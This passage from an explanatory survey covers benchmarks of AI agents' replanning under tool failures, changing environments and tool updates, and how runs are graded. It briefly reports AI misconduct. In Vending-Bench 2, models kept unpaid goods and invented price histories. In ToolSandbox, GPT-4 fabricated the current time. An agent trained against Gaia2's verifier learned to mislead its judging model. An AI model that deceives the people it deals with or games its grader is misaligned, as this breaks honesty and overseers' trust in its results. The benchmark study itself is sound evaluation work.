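| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 | 59.75 → 65.25 | 30.00 → 42.50 | 6.75 → 43.25 | 9.00 → 34.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00 | 49.00 → 75.50 | 27.00 → 39.50 | 5.75 → 27.75 | 6.00 → 25.25 |
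| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.75 | 68.00 → 71.25 | 34.75 → 46.75 | 12.00 → 25.50 | 9.75 → 19.75 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75 | 60.00 → 66.25 | 32.50 → 37.00 | 8.00 → 14.75 | 8.50 → 17.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.50 | 36.50 → 44.25 | 22.75 → 25.25 | 9.50 → 9.25 | 7.25 → 9.00 |

Gemini's rise from 6.75% to 43.25% is hard to attribute to better replanning. After a silent transient failure, the agent only has to call the same tool again and can keep the rest of its plan. Gemini could already do this, since even without a warning it completed nearly 60% of the tasks when the failure came with an error message. When failures were silent, it mostly lacked a reason to doubt the data.

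The silent failures are designed to be obvious. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write the false data and told it to make errors that an agent could spot with common sense or basic logic, without outside checks. So the low scores under the standard prompt mainly show that agents trust tools by default. A warning doesn't help every model. For example, MiniMax-M2.7 did no better with one.

Explicit permanent failures are a better test of replanning, because with an error message the agent doesn't have to judge whether to trust the tool's output. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results at each level show where the difficulty lies. Each figure is the number of successes in 100 runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

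| Level | No failure | Explicit, permanent | Explicit, permanent, with warning | Silent, permanent | Silent, permanent, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: single chain | 82 | 5 | 39 | 0 | 6 |
| 2: substitute for one step | 74 | 68 | 75 | 21 | 47 |
| 3: substitute for a longer stretch | 74 | 38 | 41 | 7 | 12 |
| 4: several choices | 49 | 28 | 32 | 11 | 14 |

The agent did almost as well as when nothing had failed if it was warned that a tool was gone and could replace a single step. When it had to replace a longer part of the plan, its successes fell from 74 to 38. The warning made little difference there, so the drop reflects trouble with replanning and can't be explained by the agent trusting its tools by default.

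The results at level 1 have another cause. The correct response is to stop, but only the warning prompt permits this. The standard prompt requires the agent to complete every part, so an agent that continues after a permanent failure is arguably following its instructions. Level 1 accounts for all of Gemini's apparent improvement under explicit permanent failures. With the warning, its successes rose from 9 to 60 out of 100 at level 1 but went from 111 to 110 out of 300 at the other three levels combined.

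ToolMaze therefore measures both trust and replanning, in proportions that depend on the failure and the level. An average over all four levels also reflects whether the agent thinks it is allowed to stop. Zhu and colleagues used the warning prompt only for runs with failures, so their results don't show whether the prompt makes agents doubt good data.

### Telling the agent that something is wrong

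*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, August 2026) tested a more specific kind of help, a program that checks each tool result before the agent reads it. The program learns simple rules from failure-free runs of other tasks. For example, it may learn that a price is always positive, or that the flight number in a result always matches the one in the request. When a result breaks a rule, the program leaves the result unchanged and adds a note with the broken rule and a list of tools that might help, usually the same tool and its substitutes. The agent could already call every tool on the list, and it can ignore the note.

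In an audit on the two hardest levels of ToolMaze, the monitor flagged about 80% of silent failures and 1.4% of correct results. The main experiment used 80 tasks from these levels, all with silent failures. Four models from DeepSeek and Alibaba attempted each task with and without the monitor, using the warning prompt in both conditions. They succeeded in 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without the monitor and 90 (28.1%) with it. In a separate test, MiniMax M3's successes rose from 5 of 80 to 20.

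The gain could have come from learning that a result was bad or from the list of tools. Panthi and Abdelfattah separated the two on 57 new tasks with two DeepSeek models, which gave 114 runs per condition. This time they attached a general caution to every tool result:

| What the agent saw | Successes in 114 runs |
|---|---|
| Tool results only | 29 |
| Results with a caution | 30 |
| Results with a caution and a list of tools | 43 |

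So the caution alone added almost nothing to the warning already in the prompt, and the improvement came from the list. In a separate comparison, with the list included in both cases, a note naming the exact fault did no better than a general caution (40 successes against 43). But with so few runs, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more, so a precise diagnosis may still help.

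This suggests that on the harder tasks, the agent has to both doubt a result and connect the failure to tools it already has. The list helps with the second step, so an agent that replanned well would need it less. Even with the monitor, 230 of the 320 runs in the main experiment failed.

The monitor can also do harm. On 114 runs without tool failures, the agents succeeded 74 times both with and without it, because it rescued five runs and spoiled five others.

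### Why the failures sit at fixed points

Zhu and colleagues chose to make tools fail at fixed points. Making each call fail with some probability would be simpler, but agents would be hard to compare because one might meet a failure in its first call and another might meet none. A failure might also hit a tool that the agent never uses, or one with no substitute, and then success would be little evidence of replanning.

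In ToolMaze, each task comes with a rule for which call will fail and what it will return. Where the agent can choose between several routes, the first tool it picks fails and the alternatives then work normally, so it can't avoid the failure by happening to choose the right tool. Because the designers know which routes remain, they can also calculate the shortest recovery, which they need for the cost measure.

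Liu and colleagues use randomness only before the test. When several sets of blocked tools would leave the right number of plans, a random seed picks one set, and every model faces the same blocks. They repeated the blocked test with three other seeds on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B, and accuracy varied by no more than 3 points.

The drawback of fixed points is that the score doesn't show how often an agent would fail in use. It measures success given that a failure occurs. If a share $q$ of real tasks involve such a failure, the overall success rate is

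$$(1 - q) \cdot S_{\text{clean}} + q \cdot S_{\text{failure}},$$

where $S_{\text{clean}}$ and $S_{\text{failure}}$ are the success rates without and with the failure. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures for silent transient failures and $q$ at 1%, overall success falls from 71.25% to 70.6%. The drop is small because the failure is rare. But a rare silent error can still be expensive if the agent acts on the false data and nobody notices.

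### Do the artificial failures resemble real ones?

The kinds of failure are realistic enough, since services time out, companies withdraw tools, and some tools fail silently. Panthi and Abdelfattah describe an incident from a published study of one working agent system, in which the agent read a stored error page as if it were content and wrote a confident, invented analysis of it. People reading the output were the first to catch 70% of that system's silent failures.

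To see whether ToolMaze's failures behave like these, they wrote eight new types of fault modelled on incidents from the same study. The person who wrote the faults didn't know the monitor's rules. They put the faults into the same 80 tasks, at the tools that ToolMaze corrupts. The monitor caught only about 46% of them. In one breakdown, it caught 25 of 30 broken values in structured data but only 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible text. It had no effect on how many tasks the agents completed.

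One reason is that these faults rarely stopped the agents. Without the monitor, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 67.5% of the tasks and V4 Pro 65%. With ToolMaze's own faults in the same tasks, they had completed 17.5% and about 16%. Scoring may explain part of this difference, since the agent is supposed to retry or change route after one of ToolMaze's own faults but could pass a run with one of the new faults without doing either.

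But completed tasks weren't always correct. In the runs where the researchers could trace a false value, it reached a later tool call or the final answer about one time in five, and roughly two thirds of those runs still passed. So ToolMaze may exaggerate how often silent failures stop a task, while a simple completion score can miss the harm they do.

The artificial failures also seem to be far more common than real ones. Panthi and Abdelfattah ran the same kind of monitor on recorded responses from 427 public tools, and it flagged 0.8% of the responses it checked. The flagged responses came from 54 of the tools, and some were probably harmless. By contrast, every task in ToolMaze's failure runs contains at least one planned failure.

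Both benchmarks also make recovery safer than it would be in a live service. In PlanBench-XL, the tools only return stored values, so a wrong call only uses up a turn. Some ToolMaze tools take actions, but when one fails, the simulator returns the error instead of carrying out the action. Retrying is therefore always safe. In a real booking system, a request that times out may still have gone through, and an agent that tries again could book the same flight twice. A careful agent would check for an existing reservation first, but ToolMaze gives no credit for that and may count the extra call as waste.

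Panthi and Abdelfattah note that none of their experiments measured recovery from naturally occurring failures. PlanBench-XL and ToolMaze don't measure it either, because the researchers planned every failure. In both benchmarks only the tools fail, so neither tests an agent whose tools all work while prices change or new events make its plan obsolete.

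## How do benchmarks make the world change during a task?

A plan can become outdated even when every tool works, for example because a friend moves a meeting, a fare goes up, or a company replaces the booking tool its agent used yesterday. To include such changes, benchmark designers have to decide when each change happens, whether the agent gets a message about it, and how to give every model the same test.

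### Events that arrive on their own

Gaia2's simulated smartphone runs on Meta's Agents Research Environments (ARE), a platform described in *ARE* (2025). An ARE environment is a set of apps, such as email, a calendar and a cab service. Each app keeps its own data and has tools for reading or changing it. ARE treats everything that happens as an event, whether the agent sends a message, the user replies or a scheduled email arrives. It holds upcoming events in a queue and logs each one as it happens.

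Designers can schedule an event for a fixed time or for a set time after another event. A dependency graph records which events must come before others. For example, a colleague can't answer the agent's question until the agent has asked it, so the designer schedules the answer for a set time after the question. An event can also depend on a condition. For example, a ride cancellation happens only if the agent has booked a ride.

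The agent isn't notified of every event. At the lowest setting, it is notified only of the user's messages. The medium setting, which Gaia2 uses, adds incoming emails, messages and calendar events, and the highest setting covers all events. The scaffold inserts any waiting notifications before the model's next step. Without a notification, the agent can still discover a change by opening the right app.

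In one example, a user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from their mother and forward it to their father. The agent asks her in the chat app and looks there for the answer, but she sends the password by email. The agent has to react to the email notification instead of continuing to watch the chat.

In ARE, the clock runs while the model thinks. An agent with nothing to do can call a tool that waits for a set period or until the next notification. ARE then jumps from event to event, so a scenario covering several hours can finish in minutes. The clock stops when the agent has reported back and it is the user's turn.

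### Ordering the cab

The cab task, in which the agent asks the user's colleagues who is ordering the cab and orders it itself after three minutes without an answer, uses most of these parts. A sensible run looks like this:

1. Read the calendar to find out who is coming.
2. Send each of them the question.
3. Wait.
4. Check for replies.
5. If there are none, order the cab.

An agent fails if it orders the cab immediately or too late. Suppose the last message goes out at 9:00 and the agent takes a minute to think before each call. It calls the wait tool at 9:01, waits three minutes, checks for replies at 9:05 and orders the cab at 9:06. It made the right calls in the right order, but it should have ordered the cab at 9:03. The verifier allows only a limited tolerance around the due time.

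The agent could have planned for its own slowness. If it had checked the clock and waited only one minute, it would have looked for replies at 9:03 and ordered the cab at 9:04.

### Scores by ability

Gaia2 has 1,120 scenarios. People wrote 800 of them, set on ten simulated phones with 12 apps each, and sorted them by the main ability they test. The other 320 are two harder versions of 160 of these. One version adds random tool errors and distractions such as spam, and the other replaces some apps with agents that the main agent has to instruct by message. Froger and colleagues ran each scenario three times. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for four models from 2025, all since overtaken. "High" is the setting for how much GPT-5 reasons before it acts.

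| Ability | What the agent has to do | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Make many changes in the right order | 69.2 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 34.2 |
| Search | Combine information from several places | 79.6 | 60.6 | 57.7 | 36.0 |
| Ambiguity | Ask about unclear or impossible requests | 51.9 | 27.3 | 18.1 | 8.3 |
| Adaptability | Respond to events during the task | 40.4 | 42.1 | 17.5 | 24.0 |
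| Time | Act at the right moment | 0.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| Noise | Cope with tool errors and distractions | 35.4 | 31.2 | 20.4 | 18.8 |
| Agent2Agent | Work through other agents | 17.9 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 18.3 |
| Average | | 42.1 | 37.8 | 25.8 | 20.1 |

The adaptability scenarios come closest to testing replanning. In one, the user is going to view a property with a friend, and the agent has to update the calendar if the friend suggests another property or time. GPT-5 scored 29 points lower on these scenarios than on execution, but the two sets contain different tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to replanning alone. Still, an agent can be good at finding information and bad at reacting to events. xAI's Grok 4, for example, succeeded in 57.5% of the search runs but only 4.4% of the adaptability runs.

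### When thinking takes time

GPT-5 scored 0.0% on the timed scenarios, at least partly because it took too long to generate text. When Froger and colleagues ran the scenarios again in an "instant" mode, in which generating text took no simulated time, GPT-5's score rose to 34.4%. That put it ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet without extended thinking, which rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

The same trade-off appears within a single model. These are GPT-5's scores at three reasoning settings, with the clock running normally:

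| Reasoning setting | Execution | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9 | 5.2 |
| Low | 52.7 | 2.3 |
| High | 69.2 | 0.0 |

More reasoning made GPT-5 better at carrying out long tasks and worse at meeting deadlines. A timed score combines the two effects:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{right actions}) \times P(\text{in time} \mid \text{right actions})$$

The instant mode gives a rough estimate of the first factor. For Sonnet, dividing 8.1 by 26.7 suggests that it acted in time in about 30% of the runs where it would have chosen the right actions. For GPT-5 at the high setting, the figure is zero. (The estimate is rough because events reach the agent at different points in its work in the two modes.)

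The second factor depends on the provider's hardware and how busy the service is, as well as on the model. Froger and colleagues corrected for outages and rate limits, but ordinary generation time still counted. Faster servers could therefore raise GPT-5's score without any improvement in its planning. The scaffold also matters because it lets the agent take only one action at a time, while some scenarios call for several actions within a short window.

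The lower score is still often the right one for choosing an agent to deploy, because the model's thinking takes time in real use. Someone waiting for a cab gains nothing from a correct decision that arrives too late. The instant score is more useful to a developer who wants to know what to fix. GPT-5 failed about two thirds of the timed runs even in instant mode, so speed was not its only problem. Froger and colleagues suggest that future agents should reason briefly about routine steps and save longer reasoning for hard ones.

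### A clock that waits for the agent

A benchmark can also let time pass only when the agent acts. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. It emails suppliers, researches products and instructs a second agent to restock the machine, collect the cash and set prices. Each action moves the simulated clock forward, and one tool skips to the next day. The clock doesn't move while the model thinks, so the model's speed doesn't affect its score.

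In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. This version added dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to a summary, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. An agent that has planned its stock around a delivery has to replan when the delivery doesn't come.

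The newest results are from September 2026, in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each model starts with $500, and the figures are averages over several runs:

| Model | Developer | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

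Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times as much as the best model made. This estimate is useful, but it is weaker evidence than an actual human score would be. Small differences between models may be due to chance. On the leaderboard, Opus 5's average has a margin of ±$2,094, which is larger than its lead over Opus 5.5.

The balance depends on much more than replanning, including prices, bargaining, record-keeping and dishonesty. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and that Opus 5.5 made up price histories when negotiating with suppliers. The company also runs a competitive version, in which several agents have machines at the same location and each one changes the market for the others. GPT-6 Sol won three of four games in this version.

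Comparing an agent's earnings with a simple program's also helps show how well the agent plans. *AutoVend* (2026) gives one agent 20 vending machines that share a warehouse. Demand differs between their locations, which include factories, campuses and offices. Four of the five LLM agents tested did worse than a program that manages the stock by fixed rules. So an agent can respond to every change in demand and still plan worse than a fixed-rule program.

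### When prices change

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to compute the best plan, which is hard to determine in the benchmarks above. The agent solves travel-planning tasks, such as choosing a hotel that suits the user, and every tool call has a price. A basic tool carries out one step and costs between 15 and 25 units. A composite tool carries out several consecutive steps in one call. Its price is the sum of the basic tools' prices plus a random amount, positive or negative, so it can be cheaper or more expensive than calling the basic tools separately.

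Let $c(i,j)$ be the price of the tool that takes the agent from the end of step $i$ to the end of step $j$. If $C(j)$ is the lowest total price of finishing the first $j$ steps, then $C(0) = 0$ and

$$C(j) = \min_{i<j} \big[\, C(i) + c(i,j) \,\big].$$

A program can fill in these values one after another to find the cheapest plan. An agent that compares the plans one by one has more work to do. Suppose every group of consecutive steps has its own composite tool, except the full sequence. A five-step task then has 15 possible plans, and an eight-step task has 127.

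Here is a small invented example. An agent has paid 18 units to establish what kind of hotel the user wants. It still has to search for hotels and choose one, either with two basic tools or with one composite tool. Then the prices change:

| | Search, then choose | Composite tool | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 20 + 17 = 37 | 40 | Two basic tools |
| New prices | 24 + 19 = 43 | 39 | Composite tool |

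The agent has already spent 18 units, so only the remaining prices matter. It will spend 57 in total if it switches to the composite tool, or 61 if it sticks to its old plan. It finds the right hotel either way, so a benchmark that only checked for success would give both choices the same score.

Liu and colleagues therefore use several measures. The cost gap is the difference between what the agent spent and the lowest possible cost, which is 4 in this example. Edit distance is the number of calls that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the agent's sequence into the cheapest one. It is 2 for the agent that keeps its old plan (replace the search with the composite tool and delete the choice). The exact match rate is the share of runs in which the agent made exactly the cheapest sequence of calls. Liu and colleagues also measure whether the agent gave the right answer and how many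 of its calls were invalid.

With fixed prices and five steps, these four models gave the right answer about equally often but differed widely in how often they found the cheapest plan:

| Model | Right answer (%) | Exactly the cheapest plan (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5 | 83.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.6 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 13.7 |

A simple rule that picks the tool with the lowest average cost per step found the cheapest plan in 10.8% of cases, not far behind GPT-4o. GPT-5's exact match rate fell below 75% at eight steps. All the models are from 2025 or earlier.

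Exact match is a harsh measure because a plan that costs one unit too much fails just like one that costs twenty too much. Models did better when Liu and colleagues made the random part of the composite prices larger, which tends to widen the price gap between the cheapest plan and the others. So when price differences were smaller, some of the failed plans probably cost only slightly too much.

### Four changes partway through

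CostBench can interrupt a run in four ways. It can ban a tool or change the user's preferences, and the agent gets a message about either change. It can also change the prices or remove some composite tools without a message. The agent sees the current prices at each step but isn't told when they have changed. The task always remains solvable.

Price changes lowered exact match rates the most, by about 20 percentage points for GPT-5 and almost 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Banning a tool lowered them by only about 5 to 10 points. In the hardest price-change setting, GPT-5 followed the cheapest plan in only 34.91% of runs. Repeated changes lowered the rates further. On seven-step tasks, Gemini's rate fell from about 45% without changes to about 10% after three price changes.

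Banning a tool should have been the harder test, since it changed the cheapest plan by an average of 0.54, compared with 0.38 for new prices, on a scale from 0 (the same sequence) to 1 (entirely different). Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble noticing the new prices. This fits the results from ToolMaze, where silent failures were much harder than explicit ones. Another possible reason is that new prices force the agent to compare all the remaining plans again, while a ban rules out one tool. Announcing the price change would help to separate the two explanations, as the warning prompt did in ToolMaze.

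### When the tools are different the next day

Tools also change between tasks, as their owners update them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is among MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Over twelve weeks, the share of remotely hosted servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. In published server code, owners had modified or removed 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version.

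To study the effect on agents, the team collected 123 servers with 1,272 tools and wrote 201 tasks for them. Claude Opus 4.5 then edited the servers' code over several rounds, choosing each time from eleven types of change seen in real updates, such as adding a tool, merging two tools, adding an optional argument or rewriting a description. Agents attempted each task with the original servers, again after three rounds of changes, and again after five. A judge model scored each run from 1 to 10 on how well it fulfilled the task.

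GPT-5.4's average fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6 started at about the same level but fell only to 6.77. Across three leading models, planning errors and errors in interpreting results each rose by about 35%, while malformed tool calls hardly increased. The agents could still operate the tools, but they used them in worse sequences.

In one task, a small change to a tool description led the agent to miss some trains. The user wanted morning train tickets from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tools, the agent passed the city names to the ticket tool and got every train between the two cities. The updated tool still accepted city names, but its description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked them up, searched for trains between just one station in each city, and missed the rest.

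Adding tools lowered scores by almost one point on average, more than any other type of change, while removing them had little effect. Sun and colleagues found a similar effect when they added useless tools to their planning tasks.

These drops may overstate how badly agents adapt, because the team wrote and checked the tasks using the original servers. Tasks selected for being solvable with one set of tools will tend to be harder with any other set. In one of the team's own tests, they replaced the current servers with real past versions on 86 tasks, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.56 to 6.63. If going back to older tools lowers scores about as much as moving to newer ones, at least part of the loss probably occurs because the tasks were built around the original tools.

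### Change within a run and between versions

Each run in MCPEvol-Bench uses one version of the tools throughout, and the agent has no memory of the previous version. An update therefore changes the tools the agent plans with but doesn't require it to replan. An update tests adaptation when the agent has kept something from before the change, such as saved instructions for a task it has already done.

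*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) has 1,588 tasks in 42 domains and six successive versions of the tools. From one version to the next, a tool may be renamed, split into several tools or merged with others. The old tool sometimes stays available beside the new one and sometimes disappears, and some descriptions are out of date. Every task can still be completed in all six versions. The benchmark has simulated users and databases, as τ-bench does, but it is not a version of τ-bench.

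A program finds the shortest known solution to each task in each version and runs it to make sure that it works. The team can then measure efficiency as well as success. For $N$ tasks, the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \cdot \min\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\hat{w}_i},\, 1\right),$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, $w_i$ is the number of calls in the shortest known solution, and $\hat{w}_i$ is the number the agent made. Each task's term is one minus ToolMaze's recovery cost, counted over the whole run, so wasted calls lower the score even when the agent succeeds.

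| Model | Success (%) | Efficiency score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold | 42.3 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.7 | 25.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.3 | 13.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.3 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 23.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0 | 20.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.3 | 17.8 |

A run counts as a success here if the agent made all the required changes to the database. It could count even if the agent also made an unwanted booking, so these figures may be too high.

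The low scores don't seem to come from poor high-level planning. In a separate experiment, an agent using the older DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded more often when it received only the relevant tools from the current version, but it did not improve further when it also received the correct sequence of tools. It still had trouble using the tools correctly, for instance getting details from the user and passing them on as the right arguments.

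Qiao and colleagues tested whether experience helps by trying four methods that turn an agent's past runs into written instructions, called skills, for later tasks. With the first version of the tools, all four methods beat the agent without skills. After updates, the advantage was less reliable, and one method did worse than the agent without skills on the third and fifth versions. On third-version tasks whose shortest solution had become longer, two of the methods scored zero, while the agent without skills scored 11%. Old instructions can evidently keep an agent looking for a solution that no longer exists.

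Updating the skill library helped only a little. With DeepSeek-V3.2, average success over the later versions was 33.9% when the library stayed the same after the first version, 34.6% when it was rebuilt from scratch after every update, and 36.8% when only the affected parts were edited.

### A world that is already in use

An agent can also be wrong about the world before anything changes. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has seven simulated applications, including ones for messaging, shopping and flights, with more than 300 tools in all. Each run starts with different data. The user may already have something in the shopping cart, or may have blocked the contact they now want to message. To send that message, the agent may first have to fix the network connection, look up the contact, unblock them and get permission. Some tools also fail temporarily during the run.

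A run counts as correct only if the agent makes every required change and no others. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 55.3% of the 47 tasks, while three human volunteers using the same tools completed 93.6% on average. Gemini made 85.8% of the required changes, which means many of its failures came late in a task or involved a detail.

The most common failure was assuming a clean start. In one run, the cart already contained a banana, and the agent added what the user wanted and paid for everything without looking. A single call to check the cart would have prevented this. Leaving out that check was a planning mistake, but not a failure to replan, because the banana was there from the start.

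### Making the same change happen twice

As with ToolMaze's fixed failures, a fair comparison needs every model to meet the same changes. The benchmarks arrange this in several ways:

| Benchmark | What changes | When | What makes it repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2 | Messages, emails and other events | During a run | A fixed schedule, starting state and random seed |
| CostBench | Prices, preferences and available tools | During a run | Seeded prices, with changes tied to the agent's progress |
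| ComplexMCP | Starting data and tool failures | Data between seeds, failures during a run | One seed for both |
| MCPEvol-Bench | Tools and their descriptions | Between versions | Stored copies of the servers |
| Δτ-Bench | Tools and their descriptions | Between versions | Six fixed versions |

ComplexMCP creates the contacts, cart and pattern of failures from a seed, a number that determines everything a random number generator produces. Reusing a seed recreates the same world. Changing it creates a different world for the same request, so an agent can't succeed by memorising the data.

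Seeds and schedules make the environment repeatable, but they don't control what the agent is doing when a change arrives. In Gaia2, an email scheduled for a certain minute may reach a fast model after it has finished a booking and a slow one before it has started, so the slow model has less to undo. Even the same model may be at a different point on another run, because response times vary. These differences can affect scores. In EgoUseBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did 20 points worse when the user's request changed after the agent had finished the first version.

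CostBench avoids the problem by tying changes to an agent's progress instead of the clock. Every agent that follows the cheapest plan meets the same change at the same step, however fast it is. This makes the comparison of replanning fairer but the test somewhat less realistic, because real prices can change regardless of an agent's progress. An agent that has already left the cheapest plan may also be in a different situation from the others when the change occurs, so the comparison is cleanest between agents that made no mistakes before the change.

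## How is a run graded when many plans would work?

Agents that meet the same change at the same point can still respond with different plans that all work. The verifier has to accept all of these plans and still reject runs that go wrong.

One small task is enough to compare the main methods. A user asks an agent to move Thursday's budget meeting to Friday at 10, and to message the two guests, Ben and Chloe, with the new time. The designers' own solution takes four calls:

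1. Look up the meeting.
2. Change its time.
3. Message Ben.
4. Message Chloe.

### Matching a reference trajectory

The simplest grader compares the agent's calls with this list. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, gives a formula for doing so position by position. If the agent makes $T$ calls $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and the reference has $M$ calls $p_1, p_2, \dots$, then

$$\text{adherence} = \frac{1}{\min(T, M)} \sum_{j=1}^{\min(T,M)} \mathbf{1}\{a_j = p_j\},$$

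where each term is 1 if the two calls match and 0 if they don't. Suppose an agent first checks that the user is free on Friday at 10, then makes the same four calls. Each of those calls now comes one place later than in the reference, so its adherence is 0, although it was more careful than the designers.

*GRAFT* (2026) also uses a looser measure, tool F1, which compares the agent's choice of tools with the reference and ignores their order. The careful run would score about 0.9. But tool F1 depends only on which tools the agent used, so an agent that moved the meeting to Saturday could get full marks.

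Another option is to collect more than one reference. *AgentLens* (2026), which scores coding agents, merges several successful runs of a task into a graph in which every complete path is a known solution. This covers more plans than a single reference does, but it can still undervalue a good plan that isn't in the graph.

### Comparing the final state

Comparing final databases, as τ-bench does, avoids these problems, but the designers have to decide how much of the environment to compare. If they check only the meeting and the two messages, they will pass an agent that deleted the user's dentist appointment to free the slot. *Agent-Diff* (2026) compares the full state of the environment before and after the run, which reveals changes like this one.

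But a grader that compares everything can reject good work. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), Cao, Driouich and Thomas describe a τ-bench task in which a customer wants to cancel a ticket that the airline's rules don't let her cancel. GPT-5 refused, then offered her a new booking, which the rules allow, and she accepted. A run passed only if the database was unchanged, so the booking would have failed it. GPT-5 passed only because the simulated customer ended the conversation before GPT-5 could make the booking.

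### Milestones and minefields

The final state of a failed run reveals little about where it went wrong, so *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), an Apple benchmark with 1,032 tasks, also grades what happens along the way. It checks for milestones, which are events that must happen during a run, and minefields, which are events that must not.

In one task, the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. The task has four milestones:

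- The phone's settings show that cellular service is on.
- The agent has searched the contacts for the right person.
- After both of these, the agent has called the messaging tool with the right arguments.
- After that, the phone's records contain a message to the right number with roughly the right text.

The agent can reach the first two in either order. The grader looks for the best way to match milestones to moments in the run without breaking the required order:

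$$\text{score}_{+} = \max_{f} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{sim}(v_i, s_{f(i)})$$

Here $m$ is the number of milestones, $v_i$ is one milestone, $s_{f(i)}$ is the moment matched to it, and $\text{sim}$ measures how well the two agree, from 0 to 1. If the run hits a minefield, its score is 0. In one impossible task, the agent cannot find out the current time, so it must not call the tool that calculates the time between two dates. GPT-4 made up the current time, called the tool and scored 0.

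The meeting task could have three milestones: the meeting has its new time, Ben has a message, and Chloe has a message. Suppose the agent does everything right except that it tells Chloe "The meeting has moved to Friday at 11". ToolSandbox can score a message's text by the words it shares, in order, with the expected text. Seven of the eight words match, so the text scores 0.875. ToolSandbox then takes the geometric mean of this and the score for the phone number, which is 1: $\sqrt{1 \times 0.875} \approx 0.94$. (A wrong number would make the mean 0.) The run therefore scores $(1 + 1 + 0.94)/3 \approx 0.98$, although Chloe will arrive an hour late.

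Milestones can also be too strict. If a milestone requires searching the contacts, an agent that instead finds Chloe's number in the meeting invitation loses credit for a correct run. Writing good milestones takes detailed knowledge of the tools and many rounds of revision, which Lu and colleagues say makes the method hard to scale.

Minefields are weak in a different way, because an agent can avoid them by doing very little. On tasks that lacked a necessary tool, Mistral-7B, a small 2024 model, averaged 76.8 out of 100, while GPT-4o averaged 42.0. On tasks that needed several tool calls, Mistral-7B averaged 9.5 and GPT-4o 80.1. Mistral-7B often failed to call tools at all, which happened to be right when the task was impossible.

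### Checking every change

Gaia2 uses the ARE verifier, which ignores everything the agent reads and checks everything it changes. For each task, people write down the smallest set of state-changing actions that solves it, and record which actions depend on others. In the meeting task, these are the change of time and the two messages. The verifier then works through the run:

1. It counts how often the agent used each state-changing tool. The counts must equal those in the solution.
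2. It takes the required actions in an order that respects their dependencies, and looks for an action by the agent that matches each one.
3. It compares some arguments exactly, such as the meeting's ID.
4. It passes flexible arguments, such as the text of a message, to a language model, which compares them with the solution under guidelines written for that tool.
5. It checks that the agent had already done everything the action depends on. If both messages depend on the change of time, the agent can message the guests in either order, but only after moving the meeting.
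6. If the task sets a delay, it checks the time. The agent may act up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. In the cab task, where the order was due at 9:03, this means between 9:02:55 and 9:03:25.

The run passes only if every required action has a match. When a task has several turns, the verifier can run after each one and stop the test at the first failure.

Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on 450 runs that people had labelled by hand. They compared it with a language-model judge that received all the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt:

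| Measure | What it means | ARE verifier | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Share of verdicts that match the labels | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Precision | Share of passed runs that deserved to pass | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Recall | Share of deserving runs that passed | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Nearly half the runs that the judge passed should have failed. The judge and the ARE verifier both used Llama 3.3 70B, so the difference comes from how they used it. The ARE verifier leaves counting, ordering and exact comparisons to a program and uses the model only for narrow questions of meaning. Even so, when the team trained an agent against an early version, the agent learned to write messages that misled the model, so the team added another check.

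The labels recorded the verdict the verifier was supposed to give, so the figures show that it applies its rules reliably, but not that the rules are always fair. The verifier accepts only the set of changes made in the solution, even if another set would do equally well. It fails an agent that uses the phone's Messages app when the solution uses Chats, and it would also fail an agent that deletes the meeting and creates a new one on Friday.

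The table shows how the four methods would grade some other runs of the meeting task, assuming an exact match to the reference, a comparison of the whole final state, and the three milestones with no minefields.

| What the agent does | Reference match | Final state | Milestones | Every change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
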